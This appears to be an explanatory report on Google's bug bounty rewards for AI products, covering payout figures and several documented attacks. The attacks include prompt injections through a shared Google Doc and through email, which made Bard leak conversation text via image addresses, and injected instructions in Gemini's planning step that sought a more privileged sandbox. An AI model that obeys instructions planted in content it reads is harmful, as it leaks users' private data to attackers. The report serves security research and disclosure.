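In spring Google changed its Chrome and Android rewards. It cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500, with multipliers for flaws that attackers can easily reach and exploit. It also phased out bonuses introduced the year before for some of the most serious types of flaw. SecurityWeek reported that researchers complained that some Chrome rewards were now a tenth of their former size.

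Android's top rewards rose by half:

| Android attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the Titan M security chip in a Pixel phone with no action by the victim, and keeping control | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same attack without keeping control | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Stealing data from the phone's secure element | $250,000 | $375,000 |

Together, the two changes mean that Google now pays less for flaws that AI tools find easily and more for those that are still hard for them to find. It has less need to pay for the easy ones because its own tools find many of them. Keverenge reports that PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws (which let an attacker run code in another user's browser) in the company's web applications. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google said it was not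 trying to save money and expected its total payments to rise in 2026.

Requiring stricter proof did not solve the open-source program's problem, and Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws there on 1 October. It still accepts reports of supply-chain weaknesses, which could let an attacker tamper with the software before it reaches users. Poireault notes that the pause does not affect reports already submitted.

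Less than two weeks later, Google raised some Chrome rewards again. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, the base reward for memory corruption rose from $500 to $2,000, and Google introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws. Kovacs (2026) describes the new amounts as a partial reversal in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Google may have cut too far in spring and discouraged reports that it wanted.

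News coverage of Google's bounties in 2026 mentions no change to the AI VRP's rules or amounts, so the October 2025 reward table still appears to be in force. The AI VRP may have less trouble with invalid reports because researchers must show an attack working on a live product, which is harder to fake than a plausible account of a coding mistake.

The AI VRP's quality multiplier may need revision. It comes from the main VRP, which reserved its highest rate for reports that explain the root cause and propose a fix. Google said in spring that AI had made both tasks "significantly easier", and told Chrome researchers to send short reports with proof that the bug exists. Android still strongly encourages proposed fixes, so Google has no single policy. But if the AI VRP still uses the old criteria, it offers up to $10,000 extra for work that a language model can now do with little effort.

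## How much has Google paid, and what did researchers find?

Google reports its AI rewards in separate totals that cover different periods. It often lists rewards from bugSWATs, its invitation-only live hacking events, on their own.

| Period | What the total covers | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | A bugSWAT on products that use language models | 35 | Over $87,000 |
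| First year from October 2023 | Ordinary AI reports | Over 150 | Over $55,000 |
| April 2025 | The AI bugSWAT in Tokyo | Over 70 | Over $400,000 |
| Up to 6 October 2025 | All AI rewards so far | Not given | Over $430,000 |
| All of 2025 | All AI rewards that year | Not given | About $890,000 |

*We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, a participant's account (Carta, 2024), gives the dates of the first event, which ended before Google extended its bounty to AI. Google (2024) also placed the event in 2023, but Google's review of 2024 repeats the $87,000 next to the first-year figure, so the $87,000 is easy to mistake for a 2024 payment.

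The same review says that one in six of the first-year reports led to "key improvements", which would be about 25. It doesn't define the phrase. The program clearly found something useful, but the figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

AI accounts for a small but growing part of what Google pays. In 2025 Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million across all its programs, according to heise online, and about 5% of that was for AI. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million and cloud services for more than $3.5 million. Google paid nearly twice as much for AI as for other kinds of abuse, for which it paid $482,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

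A year earlier, AI's share was much smaller. The $55,000 from the first year is about half a percent of the $11.8 million that Google paid in 2024. The two periods don't match exactly, and the $55,000 may leave out rewards for AI flaws reported at the two bugSWATs of 2024, which paid $370,000 for flaws in all kinds of products. AI rewards have certainly grown a lot, but these figures don't prove a sixteenfold rise.

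### What an average report earns

Rewards averaged about $370 per ordinary report in the first year, $2,500 per report at the 2023 event and $5,700 per report in Tokyo.

These figures understate the average bounty because they count every report Google received, and many reports earn nothing. In its open-source program, for example, Google rewarded only 62 of the 192 reports submitted in 2025. If Google paid only for the 25 or so first-year AI reports that led to key improvements, the average payment was $2,200, close to the figure for the 2023 event. Weak reports could therefore explain much of the gap between that event and ordinary submissions, even if Google pays the same for a good report in both.

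Researchers at an event also have several advantages. In 2023, Google offered fewer than 20 places and gave bonuses for the "coolest" bugs. For a day in Las Vegas, its security engineers sat in the same hotel suite as some of the researchers, checked their ideas against the source code and told them which ones would not work.

The average payment per report in Tokyo was ordinary for Google's events, where averages are high whatever the subject. Google's figures for 2025 work out at about $4,900 per report in Las Vegas, $5,300 in Mexico City and $12,300 at an event for cloud products in Sunnyvale, California.

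A single event produced an unusually large share of Google's AI rewards in 2025. Tokyo accounted for about 45% of them, while Google's four events that year together accounted for about 17% of its rewards overall. A few people also win a large part of the money. Roni Carta, Joseph Thacker and Justin Gardner took the first three places at the 2023 event and earned about $50,000 between them, more than half of the event's total. Thacker and Gardner host the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast, and the title of one episode, *We Won Google's AI Hacking Event in Tokyo*, suggests they did well again in 2025. Carta was a guest on it. Someone who sends Google an occasional report from home would probably earn far less than the event averages.

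### Totals that don't add up

In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn put all AI rewards to date at "over $430,000", but the payments that total appears to include add up to $542,000. Those payments come from the 2023 event, the first year of ordinary reports and the Tokyo event.

Part of the problem is that Google gave no starting date for the total. Infosecurity Magazine counted from the creation of the Abuse VRP, and heise online from the start of the AI program. Counting from the AI program excludes the 2023 event, but the other two sums still come to $455,000. "Over $430,000" is true of both that amount and the $542,000 that includes the event, though it would be a strange way to describe $542,000.

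Google also revises its event totals. It first announced $458,000 for the Mexico event (SecurityWeek, *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*) and later put the total at $566,000 for the same 107 reports. If the Tokyo total also grew after October, that would explain some of the gap.

Press reports disagree about how much of the $890,000 went through the new AI VRP:

| Outlet | Paid through the AI VRP in 2025 |
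|---|---|
| TechRadar | $350,000 |
| heise online | $390,000 |
| SecurityWeek | Over $890,000 |

SecurityWeek's figure is the least plausible. The AI VRP opened in October, and if the $890,000 includes the Tokyo event, Google awarded much of it months before then. Choosing between heise online and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* is harder. Google's short review of the year gives no total for AI and refers readers to a longer version for each program's results.

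Even by the lower figure, the AI VRP paid over six times as much in less than three months as ordinary AI reports had earned in the whole first year. However, the program opened alongside the Mexico event, where AI was one of the targets. Some of the $350,000 or $390,000 may therefore be event rewards, which makes it a poor basis for projecting a yearly total.

### A shared document that leaked conversations

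In September 2023 Google let Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, read a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Within 24 hours, Johann Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake showed that an attacker could use this feature to steal a user's conversation with Bard, according to Singh's *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*.

Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. The attacker writes instructions in a Google Doc and shares it with the victim, who doesn't have to accept it. When the victim asks Bard something that leads it to read the document, Bard follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer whose web address contains words from the conversation. The victim's browser loads the image automatically, which sends those words to the attacker. In the demonstration, the attacker received the first 20 words of the chat.

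The attack needed two weaknesses. The first was that the model followed instructions in a document it was only supposed to read. The second was an ordinary web flaw. Google had limited the sites from which Bard could load images, but the permitted addresses included Google services where anyone can run a small program. Google could stop the leak by fixing the second flaw, without first solving the much harder problem of making a model ignore hidden instructions.

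Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on 19 September, and Google confirmed the fix on 19 October, when he asked about progress. Bard still displayed images and the list of permitted sites had not changed, so he concluded that Google was probably filtering data out of the image addresses. He does not mention a reward in his account.

A Google Cloud product for building AI applications had the same kind of leak. Google confirmed the security issue in 22 minutes and later fixed it, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*.

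### Four flaws from the 2023 event

Carta and Gardner discovered almost the same leak in Bard without knowing about Rehberger's work, but used it to take email. Carta's account of the event also describes three flaws that had little or nothing to do with a language model:

| Flaw | Effect | Depended on the model? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email leak in Bard | Bard sent the text of the user's latest email to an outside server | Yes | $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus |
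| Missing ownership check in Bard | One user could have Bard describe another user's uploaded image, including any text in it | Only to describe the image | Not given |
| Overload in the Google Cloud console | An oversized request kept a server busy for 109 seconds instead of about one | No | $1,000, plus a $5,000 bonus |
| Weak signing key | Google's code contained a key made from an ordinary sentence instead of random characters | No | $1,000 |

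The image flaw shows how hard it can be to separate AI flaws from ordinary security flaws. Bard's ability to read pictures made the flaw more dangerous, since a photo might show a bank statement. But the fault was in a server that didn't check who owned the image, and an engineer would fix it the same way in an online photo album with no AI.

Thacker asked whether an outsider could forge the signatures on certain requests, and a Google engineer who looked up the answer found the signing key in the source code. Google's staff then debated in front of the researchers whether to pay. Some argued that no outsider could have guessed the key, while others pointed out that nobody would have noticed the problem without the question. The researchers had no proof of a flaw when they asked, so an ordinary report could hardly have led to this reward.

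The $87,000 total therefore covers flaws in AI products, and only some of those flaws were in how the AI behaved. Still, about three quarters of the $28,337 that Carta itemizes was for the email leak.

Google's $20,000 reward for the email leak was generous. It was more than the base reward that the AI VRP now offers for this kind of leak, and Carta's published demonstration uses a prompt that the researchers typed themselves, which on its own would be a direct prompt injection. A real attacker would have to get the victim's Bard to read the instruction, as Rehberger did with his document. Google presumably paid because an email or document could carry the same instruction.

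### Internal files in Gemini's sandbox

Carta and Gardner returned to Las Vegas in August 2024 for a bugSWAT with 16 participants, where Google gave them early access to a new version of Gemini. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes what they found in Gemini's sandbox, which isolates the code Gemini runs from the rest of Google's systems.

Carta says that breaking out of the sandbox could have earned $100,000. The pair instead followed a suggestion from a member of Google's security team and looked for information that Google had left inside. They copied out a large program file and found internal source code in it, but the security team had approved that code for public release before the launch. The file also contained technical descriptions of the categories that Google uses internally to classify user data. Google had not meant to expose these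 descriptions, though they included no data about actual users. The pair won the event's Most Valuable Hacker award for the discovery.

This was an ordinary leak, because the researchers could run their own code directly in Gemini's sandbox and didn't need to trick the model.

The researchers also tried an attack that did depend on the model. Gemini plans its work in steps, and they suspected that instructions injected into the planning step could get them a sandbox with more privileges, including access to tools such as Google Flights. The attack sometimes worked, but the model responds a little differently on each attempt, so they struggled to reproduce the result and needed Google's engineers to assess it. The engineers found that the most sensitive function, which might have let an attacker read internal files, could not be reached from the sandbox.

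### From reading email to opening shutters

The Bard attacks of 2023 could only leak information. By 2025 Gemini could also operate other products, which made the calendar attack on smart shutters possible. That attack depends entirely on the model, because a calendar that only displayed the doctored entry would show the victim odd text without opening the shutters.

In 2025, researchers found errors in Gemini's Android version that let them get past the lock screen. heise online calls these logic errors, which suggests the fault was in the checks around the model. Google rewarded research on Gemini's on-device version through its Android program, so a researcher can be paid for a flaw in an AI product without going through the AI VRP.

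In 2026 Google paid for at least one attack that relied on a model, Pillar Security's prompt injection in Antigravity. The year's largest reward story, brutecat's *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*, instead describes how a researcher who had attended the Mexico event used AI to look for flaws in more than 1,500 of the interfaces through which Google's programs exchange data.

At first the AI stopped testing each interface after a few attempts, so brutecat changed the software so that the AI couldn't finish until it had tested every function. He later split the work into small groups of related functions and passed the findings from one group to the next. The AI looked for interfaces that lacked basic checks on who was allowed to see what, and he investigated the promising leads by hand. One of them led to an attack that ran code on Google's systems.

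The flaws were conventional. Google paid $9,000 for one in a system that manages its help pages and $6,000 for another that revealed which account managers it had assigned to customers. The $500,000 in the title is more than Google paid everyone at the Tokyo event combined. But rewards like these don't belong in Google's AI total, because it defines an AI issue by the flaw, not the tool used to find it.
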